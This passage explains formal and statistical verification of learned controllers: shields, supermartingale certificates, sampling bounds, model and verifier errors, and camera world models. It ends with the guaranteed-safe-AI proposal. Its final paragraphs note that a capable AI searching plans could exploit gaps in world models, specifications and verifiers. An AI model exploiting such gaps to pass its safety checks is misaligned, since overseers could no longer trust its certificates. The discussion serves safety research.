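The starting values suggest that x₁ and x₄ are the positions of the front and rear cars and that x₂ is the front car's speed. If so, the goal excludes only states where the rear car is more than 102 ahead of the front car. The safety condition already keeps the rear car at least 10 behind, unless the front car reverses, so every safe run reaches the goal. A reversed sign would explain this, because a gap of at most 102 would be a sensible goal, and the error may be only in the printed table. A verifier would not report such an error, because the formula is well formed.

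A simple precaution is to run the verifier on a deliberately useless controller, such as one that always outputs zero. If that controller passes, the specification does not yet describe the task.

### Limits on average cost

Constrained reinforcement learning also promises safety, in a different sense. It adds a limit on a second total, the cost, to the usual objective:

maximise E[ Σ reward ] subject to E[ Σ cost ] ≤ d.

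If each unsafe step has a cost of 1 and the expected total cost is limited to d = 5, a controller may spend 500 steps in unsafe states in one run out of 100, as long as the other 99 runs have no unsafe steps. For this reason, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, consider methods that limit expected cost less suitable for safety-critical systems. Wang and Zhu add that a limit on total cost cannot express the requirement to reach a target.

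Curcio and colleagues list published results for eight algorithms of this kind on six simulated robots with a speed limit. The average violation was zero in 2 of the 48 combinations of algorithm and robot. Curcio and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a failure by the algorithms' own standard, because the algorithms were never designed to reach zero. One algorithm averaged 0.22 on the humanoid, a simulated walking figure with arms and legs, which could reflect many slight violations or a few severe ones. Even an average of zero describes only the runs tested.

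### Overrides

A shield supervises the learned controller without changing it. The shield contains a simpler backup controller and a known region in which the backup can keep the machine safe. If the learned controller is about to take the machine out of that region, the backup takes over.

Suppose a learned cruise controller always accelerates, and a shield brakes in time whenever the gap gets short. An engineer can prove that the pair keeps its distance, even though the learned controller would crash on its own. In the full claim, "this controller" therefore has to mean the learned controller, the backup and the switching rule together. If the shield checks every action, the proof can hold whatever the learned controller does, so the engineer can retrain that controller without a new proof. But a shield that intervenes constantly leaves the machine with the backup's performance, which Wang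 and Zhu describe as the weaker of the two. VEL puts the guarantee into the controller itself, which is why they say it removes the need for a shield.

Some shields for random environments guarantee only a probability of safety at each step. Žikelić and colleagues point out that the error accumulates. If each action is safe with a probability of at least 99.9%, the guarantee for 1,000 steps is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

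### A proved probability

Randomness can make the full claim unattainable. If the gusts that hit a drone follow a normal distribution, there is always a small chance of one strong enough to blow it into a wall, and no controller succeeds on every run. Yin and colleagues give the usual guarantee for such models as

P(the run satisfies ψ) ≥ 1 − ε.

This can still be a theorem about the model. It allows some runs to fail, but the bound is certain and does not depend on sampled runs.

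Žikelić and colleagues prove bounds of this kind with a relative of the Lyapunov function, which they call a reach-avoid supermartingale. A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value is never above its present one. For a required probability p, their function V must satisfy four conditions:

- V is never negative.
- V ≤ 1 in every starting state.
- V ≥ 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state.
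- From every state outside the target with V ≤ 1/(1 − p), the expected value of V falls by at least a fixed ε > 0 in one step.

If such a V exists, then from every starting state the system has a probability of at least p of reaching the target without first entering an unsafe state, with no time limit. For p = 0.95, V has to be at least 20 in the unsafe states. If V climbed from 1 to 20 in more than one run in 20, its average would rise above 1, which the fourth condition forbids. The fixed drop ε rules out runs that never reach either the target or an unsafe state, because the average of V would eventually become negative. The runs that avoid the unsafe states therefore all reach the target. Abate traces the safety half of this argument to maximal inequalities and the arrival half to convergence theorems.

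The same reasoning works for a robot in a corridor. The robot is x steps from a door, and there is a staircase at x = 7. At each step it moves one place towards the door with a probability of 0.8 and one place towards the stairs with a probability of 0.2. It starts at x = 2. Take V(x) = 2ˣ/4, which is 1 at the start. The expected next value is

0.8 × V/2 + 0.2 × 2V = 0.8V,

so V falls by a fifth on average. At the staircase V is 32, which proves that the robot reaches the door safely with a probability of at least 1 − 1/32, or 96.9%. The function 3ˣ/9 also satisfies the conditions and is 243 at the staircase, which raises the bound to 99.6%. The true probability is about 99.9%. A low bound may therefore reflect a poor choice of V more than a poor controller, just as "not proved" may reflect a weak verifier.

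The method cannot prove a probability of exactly 1 when there are unsafe states, because 1/(1 − p) would be infinite at p = 1. Žikelić and colleagues train V and the controller together as neural networks, and can also use V to check a controller that someone else has trained. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) extends the approach to continuous time and to tasks where the system must stay in the target after reaching it.

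### Probabilities from a learned model

Sometimes the engineer has to learn the equations of motion and is unsure of the result. A Bayesian neural network represents this uncertainty by giving each weight a probability distribution instead of a single value. In *Probabilistic reach-avoid for Bayesian neural networks*, Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2024) prove lower bounds on the probability, under such a model, of reaching the goal safely within a fixed number of steps.

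Wicker and colleagues divide the state space into cells and work backwards from the goal. Suppose one action takes every state in cell A to the goal with probability at least 0.95, and another takes every state in neighbouring cell B into A with probability at least 0.9. The lower bound on the probability of reaching the goal is then 0.95 from A with one step left, and 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 from B with two steps left. Choosing the action with the highest bound in each cell also produces a controller. For systems with many action variables, they train a neural network to choose the actions instead.

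On the most challenging benchmark tested, the controllers optimised for this bound had more than four times as many certifiable states as purely data-driven ones, and their average guaranteed probability was more than three times as high. Both figures compare proved lower bounds. The difference in actual success rates may be smaller, because searching for a high bound also favours controllers whose behaviour is easy to bound.

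Each bound holds for one particular learned distribution of weights. The model also draws new weights at every time step, as Wicker and colleagues note, so a bound that is correct for the model can be far too optimistic about a machine whose unknown properties do not change. Suppose the data show that a vehicle drifts by 1 at each step, but leave open whether it drifts left or right, with equal probability. If the model draws the direction afresh at each of 100 steps, the drifts largely cancel, and the vehicle almost certainly stays within 50 of its course. A real vehicle would drift the same way at every step and end up 100 away.

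### What clean test runs can establish

Simulation can also support a claim about probability, without a certificate function or bounds on sets. *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling (extended version)* (2025) contrasts statistical model checking, which runs random simulations, with exhaustive model checking. Exhaustive model checking gives hard guarantees about random systems but has to explore the model's state space, while statistical model checking needs the same amount of memory however large that space is.

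If a fixed controller completes 3,000 independent random rollouts without a failure, the engineer can state with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 0.1%. A controller that fails on average once in 2,000 runs is within that limit and has a 22% chance of passing the test.

The probability also depends on how the test draws its starting states. A controller may fail from a corner that contains 0.05% of the starting box. If the real machine usually starts there, the controller will usually fail. A proof for the whole box covers every start, however often it occurs, so it would have ruled out this failure.

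The calculation is valid only if the rollouts had no influence on the controller. In the extreme case, a controller that stores the right actions for 3,000 training starts and fails everywhere else passes all 3,000 rollouts from those starts, even though its failure rate is practically 100%.

Fresh rollouts solve that problem, but repeated testing still makes it more likely that an inadequate controller will pass. Suppose the engineer adjusts the controller after each failed test and tests the new version on a new batch. A controller with a failure rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing each time. If 20 such controllers are tested in turn, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. An engineer who plans for 20 attempts in advance can keep the overall confidence at 95% by requiring about 6,000 clean rollouts per batch instead of 3,000.

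There is a theory for samples that do guide the design. In scenario optimisation, the engineer chooses d parameters so that a constraint holds in N random scenarios. Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, use the following condition:

N ≥ (2/ε) · (ln(1/β) + d).

With this many scenarios, there is confidence 1 − β that the chosen parameters violate the constraint with probability at most ε. For ε = 0.1% and β = 5%, N is about 8,000 for a single parameter and about 24,000 for the oscillator program's nine parameters. The theorem also requires the constraint to be convex in the parameters, which is generally not the case for the coefficients of a controller in a closed loop.

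Smith and colleagues apply the idea to a simulated racing drone. While the drone flies, their program searches for a ball of states from which a learned controller can be trusted to overtake safely. It simulates a batch of runs that start inside the ball, and if any run fails, it shrinks the ball and tries again with a new batch. They treat the earlier rounds as constructing the ball and only the last as verifying it, because only the last batch tests a ball that is already fixed. They leave a guarantee for the whole procedure, including retries, to future work.

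### What SMC-ES guarantees

The title of the SMC-ES paper promises "formally verified control policies", and the verification is statistical. A scenario is a starting state and a sequence of disturbances, drawn at random from the environment model. Curcio and colleagues guarantee, with confidence at least 1 − δ, that the controller has a probability of at most ε of violating a safety constraint or earning less than a stated total reward γ in such a scenario. In the experiments, ε and δ are both 1%.

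The algorithm trains a neural network on a small collection of scenarios by randomly perturbing its parameters, much as VEL does. It then tests the network on new random scenarios, adds any failures to the training collection, and repeats the cycle until a test finds none. The final test properly uses scenarios that did not guide the training.

However, Curcio and colleagues state no correction for repeated tests, and their proof covers only a single test. This probably does little harm in practice. About 460 scenarios without a failure are enough for ε = δ = 1%, but they report that a controller had to pass well over 1,000 in a row. A controller with a 1% failure rate would have less than a 0.005% chance of doing that, so even with 100 attempts, the total risk of certifying such a controller would stay below the permitted 1%.

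The paper's introduction describes a policy guaranteeing that the humanoid "never falls regardless of its initial state", which is harder to defend. The definition permits failure in up to 1% of scenarios, or 10 falls in 1,000 runs, and each run has a fixed length. "Never" would require a proof for every scenario and for unlimited time.

The humanoid's guaranteed reward was 12,240, higher than the average reward of any of the ten reinforcement learning methods it was compared with. With random errors of about 1% in sensors and motors, a separately trained controller still had a guaranteed reward of 10,978. Training took 16.6 hours on up to 1,000 processors, about 10,900 processor-hours in total, whereas the reinforcement learning methods took 5 to 20 hours on a single graphics card.

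Statistical checks need only a simulator, so they can handle models that would be very hard to enclose in sets. SMC-ES takes its testing routine from *Simulation-Based Design of Industry-Size Control Systems With Formal Quality Guarantees* (2025), which applies the routine to a model with 1,276 equations and 152 continuous state variables. The search found designs with tight statistical guarantees within a few hours on an ordinary workstation.

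## From the certified model to the running machine

A machine with a valid certificate can still crash. Its surroundings may not behave as modelled, the installed program may differ from the formula that the verifier analysed, or the verifier may contain a bug. Model errors are the hardest of these to find, because every tool that relies on the model has the same errors.

### A faulty controller with a valid proof

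*On proving that an unsafe controller is not proven safe* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2024) describes an automated-driving controller that is wrong but has a proof of safety. The car must stop before any obstacle in its lane. The model repeats four steps: the environment sets the obstacle's position, an ordinary driving program requests an acceleration, a safety controller either accepts the request or replaces it with full braking, and the car moves for at most T seconds. The specification requires that the car never pass the obstacle.

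No controller can avoid an obstacle that appears right in front of a moving car, so the model has to exclude that case. It does so with the seemingly reasonable assumption that the car still has room to brake whenever the environment picks a position. The safety controller accepts a request if the car could accelerate at its maximum for T seconds without passing the obstacle. This test is faulty because it doesn't check whether the car could stop afterwards.

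Suppose the car is stationary 1 m from the obstacle, T is 1 second, the maximum acceleration is 2 m/s² and the assumed braking is 3 m/s². The driving program requests 1.8 m/s². The safety controller accepts the request because even the maximum acceleration would take the car only as far as the obstacle in 1 second. After that second, the car has covered 0.9 m and is moving at 1.8 m/s. It needs 1.8²/(2 × 3) = 0.54 m to stop but has only 0.1 m left. Stopping in that distance would take more than 16 m/s² of braking, which no ordinary car can manage.

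On a road, the car would hit the obstacle. In the model, the assumption about braking room applies again in the next round, so the environment must place the obstacle at least 0.54 m ahead of the car. The obstacle jumps from 1 m to at least 1.44 m, and the car never passes it. Selvaraj and colleagues proved this model safe with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine programs with equations of motion. The proof is correct, but it depends on obstacles moving farther ahead when the car gets too close.

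Their remedy is an extra condition on the loop invariant, the property that the proof shows to hold after every round. In every state that satisfies the invariant, the environment must still be able to make certain moves that the engineer lists, such as leaving the obstacle where it is. The invariant in the faulty proof is only that the car has not passed the obstacle. The car at 0.9 m satisfies this invariant, but the environment can no longer leave the obstacle at 1 m, so the condition fails.

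The stronger invariant "the car has room to brake" meets the condition. The example run shows that the faulty controller does not preserve this invariant, so the proof now correctly fails. A correct safety test would also reserve the braking distance. For the car at rest, it would accept maximum acceleration only with at least 1 + 2²/(2 × 3) ≈ 1.67 m of free road.

The same faulty controller can also pass because the model excludes every situation in which the controller matters. In another version of the model, the driving program never requests an acceleration that would take the car further in T seconds than its current braking distance. A car at rest has a braking distance of zero, and every run in the model starts at rest, so the car never moves and the proof covers only a stationary car. Selvaraj and colleagues give a further condition to expose assumptions of this kind.

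Optimisation makes these errors more dangerous. A controller that never leaves room to brake arrives sooner, so an objective that rewards speed favours controllers that depend on the obstacle moving.

### Several candidate models

Even a model with sensible assumptions contains inexact numbers. An engineer can add a bounded disturbance to cover the difference between the model and the machine, but if the bound is wide enough for every possible machine, there may be no controller that can be proved safe. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) instead starts from a set of candidate models, each with its own control program and safety proof.

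The running machine takes only actions that every remaining candidate model allows. After each action, monitors check whether each candidate could have produced the observed change of state, and the machine drops those that could not. KeYmaera X derives the monitors from the models, with proofs that the monitors are correct.

For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s may have brakes that slow it at 4, 6 or 8 m/s², which gives stopping distances of 50, 33 or 25 m. As long as all three candidates remain, the car has to start braking 50 m before an obstacle. If a short brake test slows it at 8 m/s², that rules out the two weaker candidates, and 25 m is enough. One version of Fulton and Platzer's algorithm gives priority to actions that rule out candidates, because a smaller set leaves the controller more freedom.

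The guarantee depends on the set containing an accurate model and on all remaining candidates always allowing at least one action in common. If every candidate is wrong, observations may eventually rule them all out, but the controller may take an unsafe action first. Fulton and Platzer therefore provide ways to enlarge the set beforehand. Each one changes the equations, the control program and the proof together, so every new candidate has its own proof.

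### Equations learned from data

When nobody can write down the equations, a program may be able to find them. Wang and Zhu, in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models*, present VELM, which searches for formulas that fit recorded changes of state. The formulas can contain arithmetic, sines and cosines. For the cart-pole, one of the equations it found is

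new position = old position + 0.02 × speed,

which is what one would expect with a control period of 0.02 s. Wang and Zhu prefer formulas to neural networks here because the computed sets stay tighter over long runs.

VELM then adds an error interval. If f is the learned formula, the next state can be anywhere in

f(s, a) + [−ε, ε],

where ε is large enough to cover every recorded transition. On this model, VELM looks for a simple controller that imitates a trained neural network as closely as possible, subject to Verify = true. The simple controller is linear, with coefficients that change over time. When the network next explores the real environment, VELM shields it, with the simple controller as the backup.

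The weak point is ε, because the largest error in the data may be smaller than the largest possible error. Suppose someone fixes f and then records 999 fresh transitions. If the next transition comes from the same distribution, the chance that its error exceeds all the earlier ones is at most 1 in 1,000. Over a run of 200 steps, the chance of at least one such error could be as high as 20%. VELM also estimates ε from the same data it used to fit f, which tends to make ε too small. In addition, a new controller may visit states where there are few data.

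Wang and Zhu assume that, with enough data, the true next state rarely falls outside the interval. They aim for a small probability of unsafe behaviour during training and do not claim certainty about the real environment. The first controller has no such limit, because it explores before any model exists. They report significantly fewer safety violations than earlier methods, which is a weaker result than "verified" might suggest.

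### Cameras

Many machines estimate their state from camera images, and no equation gives the image a camera will record at a given place. One solution is to leave the images out of the model. In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) assume that the estimated state is the true state plus an error e within known bounds, and let an opponent choose the worst error at every moment.

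In the scalar system x⁺ = x − kx with k = 0.7, a controller that acts on x + e, where e is an error, gives the next state 0.3x − 0.7e. From a start between 0.8 and 1, the state after two steps is at most 0.09 + 0.91E, where E is the largest possible size of e. The system therefore stays within the target [−0.4, 0.4] for errors up to 0.34.

For controllers with a simple structure, Lin and colleagues can compute the worst case exactly. For neural networks, they first use a network verifier to bound every action the error might cause, which makes the result more conservative but still sound. They also propose running the analysis for many settings of a controller and keeping the setting with the largest safety margin.

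The bound has to hold for every image the machine will process. An average error cannot establish this, because a network whose distance estimates are off by 0.2 m on average may be off by 10 m in low sun.

The alternative is to train a second network that generates the image for each state. This network replaces the camera in the closed loop, so the verifier can compute bounds all the way from state to image to action. Earlier versions used generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn a state and some random noise into an image. The noise has no physical meaning, so it is unclear which noise values correspond to real conditions. A verifier that covers all of them must also account for images that the camera would never record.

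In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) removed the noise, so that each state has exactly one image. They trained their model to be most accurate in the pixels that influence the controller, and added a penalty when the controller reacts differently to the real and generated images.

Without the penalty on actions, the mountain car model produced slightly more accurate pictures, but the simulated car strayed from its real path by an average of 3.05% of the range of each state variable. With the penalty, the deviation was 0.07%. The final models for the mountain car, cart-pole and pendulum deviated by 0.07% to 0.8%. On a car-braking task the deviation was 4.45%, only slightly better than the 5.26% of a GAN. These are averages over 20 starting states, so they do not bound the deviation in the worst run.

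The penalty makes the controller harder to optimise. Geng and colleagues found that, with a very heavy penalty, the image model fits the given controller rather than the camera. This does not undermine their certificates for the learned loop, because they verify fixed controllers. But if a search changes the controller's parameters, the new controller may react to pixels that the image model reproduces badly, so the engineer has to measure the fidelity again and perhaps retrain the image model.

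A single image per state also leaves out fog, dusk and rain. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, represent this variation with a few extra inputs to the image model, each standing for a physical condition such as lighting and limited to a range. A proof then covers every combination of conditions within those ranges, even if the conditions change at every step. They fit the model to the images alone, without tuning it to the controller.

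In their main test, a car must stop before a stationary obstacle, starting from up to 60 m away at speeds of up to 30 m/s. They divided these starting states into 10,000 cells and tried to prove each cell safe or find an unsafe run in it. In the table, structural similarity measures how well a generated image preserves the structure of the real one, and 1 means identical.

| Image model | Parameters | Structural similarity | Cells proved safe | Cells with an unsafe run | Undecided |
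|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, greyscale | 430,000 | 0.449 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Akinwande and colleagues' model, colour | 29,000 | 0.823 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

The greyscale GAN's images resemble the simulator's poorly, although its row looks better because it leaves no cells undecided. The colour model is more faithful, and nearly all of its undecided cells are ones that Akinwande and colleagues had not yet analysed.

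In most of the unsafe cells, no controller could prevent a collision. According to the printed equations, full braking slows the car at 7.93 m/s², so it needs about 57 m to stop from 30 m/s. This makes a collision unavoidable from nearly a third of the starting region.

Ease of proof also influenced the choice of components. The colour results use a perception network that misjudges distance by 0.38 m on average. A larger network of another type was off by only 0.17 m, but the verifier could prove only 10 cells for it in 10 hours of computing, compared with 120 for the less accurate network.

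Both groups state that their guarantees hold only for the closed loop with the learned images. Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested their models on simulator frames, so gaps remain between the learned images and the simulator, and between the simulator and a real road. A measured similarity of 0.823 cannot be converted into metres of stopping distance. A bound on how far the real path can differ from the modelled one would help. If that difference were at most 0.3 m, a certificate that the modelled car always stops at least 0.5 m short would leave the real car a margin of at least 0.2 m. Geng and colleagues leave a statistical bound of this kind to future work.

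### The program that actually runs

Even with a perfect model, the proof covers one formula for the controller, and the machine may run a different one. For example, VEL's certificates apply to the smoothed version of Wang and Zhu's programs, but an engineer who copies the printed program into a car or robot would naturally use an ordinary "if".

For the oscillator's starting controller, the boundary at x₂ = 0.3 lies at x₁ ≈ −0.192. There the "then" branch gives an action of −3.52 and the "else" branch gives 2.55. The ordinary program takes the "then" branch, while the smoothed program weights both branches equally and outputs about −0.48. Over one control period of 0.05 s, this difference in action changes the velocity by about 0.15, which is more than the width of the target.

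The blend also extends well beyond the boundary. At a fixed x₂, the weights change from 1% to 99% over a distance of about 0.32 in x₁. Even at the centre of the target, the smoothed program outputs 0.48 and the ordinary one 0.35. The search changed this controller after it failed verification, so the numbers for the verified controller will differ, but the distinction between the smoothed and ordinary programs still applies.

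The simplest solution is to install the smoothed formula itself. An engineer who needs a real "if" statement can instead verify the program with its jump by splitting each computed set at the boundary.

Next to the boundary, even the smallest rounding error in the condition can make the ordinary program choose the other branch, which changes its action by about 6. In the smoothed program, an error of a millionth in the condition changes the action by less than two millionths. The proof must allow for coarser rounding. For example, a motor that accepts 256 evenly spaced commands between −10 and 10 can be off by up to 0.04, which the verifier can cover by widening the set of possible actions by 0.04 on each side.

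Timing can cause more serious trouble. VEL's model applies each action at the instant of the reading, but a real computer needs time to compute the action. In the scalar system, a gain of 1.5 gives x⁺ = −0.5x, so the distance from zero halves at every step. If each action arrives one full period late, the next state is the current x minus 1.5 times the previous x, and the state oscillates with swings that grow by about 22% per step.

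The engineer can cover a known delay by storing the pending action as an extra state variable and verifying the delayed loop. If the timing is irregular, the model must allow a range of intervals. In Selvaraj and colleagues' model, the car may move for any time up to T before the controller acts again, so a valid proof covers early and uneven readings, but not a computer that misses the deadline T.

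### When the verifier is wrong

The verifier is itself a program, and its own arithmetic can make a "proved" verdict false. Single-precision numbers, which neural network software commonly uses, cannot represent 16,777,217. The computer rounds it to 16,777,216. Now take the formula

y = (x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216,

which in exact arithmetic is just x. If x lies between 0 and 1, a verifier that rounds to the nearest number computes 0 for both ends of the range and concludes that y is always 0. It would then certify that y never exceeds 0.5, which is false. A careful verifier rounds lower ends down and upper ends up. It gets the range [0, 2], which is loose but contains every true value.

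Even if the verifier rounds carefully, the controller may behave differently on its own hardware than the proof says it will. For example, at x = 1 the formula (x + 10^9) − 10^9 equals 1, but a single-precision program outputs 0, so a proof that the output is at least 0.5 would hold for the formula but not for the program. Adding the same numbers in a different order can also change the result, so two computers may disagree about the same controller. The formula is contrived, but a network sums thousands of terms, and nothing in a correctness loss discourages large terms that nearly cancel.

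Numerical precision matters for refutations too. Akinwande and colleagues recompute each apparently unsafe run in more precise arithmetic before they count it. This prevents false alarms, but it doesn't catch a wrongly accepted controller, because there is no apparently unsafe run to recompute.

One defence is to make the proof checkable. KeYmaera X breaks a claim into smaller claims by fixed logical rules until only trivial ones remain. A poor strategy for choosing the rules may fail to find a proof, but it cannot make a false claim pass as long as the program implements the rules correctly. Certificate functions can also be checked after they are found. For example, someone else can test a Lyapunov function's conditions with a different solver. If a reachability tool returns only "verified", there is no proof or certificate to inspect, so an independent check means repeating the analysis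 with another tool.

### Why search makes verifier bugs matter more

Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts 1 in 1,000 incorrect controllers. An engineer who designs one controller and checks it once runs a risk of at most 0.1%. A search that tries 1,000 incorrect candidates, with independent errors, has a chance of

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

of accepting at least one. It also stops at the first acceptance, so a false one ends the search before it reaches a correct controller.

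Errors in a real verifier are unlikely to be independent. Neighbouring candidates may all trigger the same bug or all miss it, which could make the risk lower than 63%. But gradient search raises the risk. Suppose a bug makes the verifier skip one of the pieces when it splits a box. Any parameter change that moves the unsafe states into the skipped piece reduces the computed loss, just as a real improvement would, so the search moves towards parameters that trigger the bug.

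A final check with a different verifier, not used in the search, greatly reduces the risk of accepting an incorrect controller. If it also accepts 1 in 1,000 incorrect controllers, and its errors are independent of the first verifier's, a wrong candidate has a one in a million chance of passing both. Over 1,000 wrong candidates, the total risk is about 0.1%. Two tools that share a library for bounding networks will also share its bugs, so the engineer should choose tools with as little common code as possible. Simulating the accepted controller takes even less computation and catches any error that appears in a fair share of runs.

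None of these checks can detect an error in the model. Both verifiers would correctly accept the car whose obstacles move out of the way.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes the same arrangement for advanced AI systems. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model. ARIA, a British government research agency, set up its Safeguarded AI programme to develop this approach.

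The most obvious objection is that researchers cannot yet formally relate a 29,000-parameter image model to the camera it replaces, and many of the harms people fear from advanced AI depend on biology, markets or human decisions, which are much harder to model. Supporters can answer that a world model may be cautious instead of exact, and that the first uses can be narrow, such as balancing a power grid. If observations contradict the model, the system can hand over to a simple backup, much as Fulton and Platzer's monitors reject a candidate. This answer is convincing for tasks that have a known safe state and fail slowly enough for the backup to take over, but weaker for advice or software that people act on long after the system has produced it.

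Another objection is that nobody can write "causes no harm" as a formula. Narrow tasks also ease this problem, because a limit on voltage is easy to state, but the guarantee then covers less.

Search becomes more dangerous as the system doing it becomes more capable. A capable AI that proposes plans until one passes will find gaps in the world model and the specification as readily as bugs in the verifier. A small, independently written proof checker can deal with the bugs, but to deal with the gaps, people still have to judge whether the mathematics describes the world.
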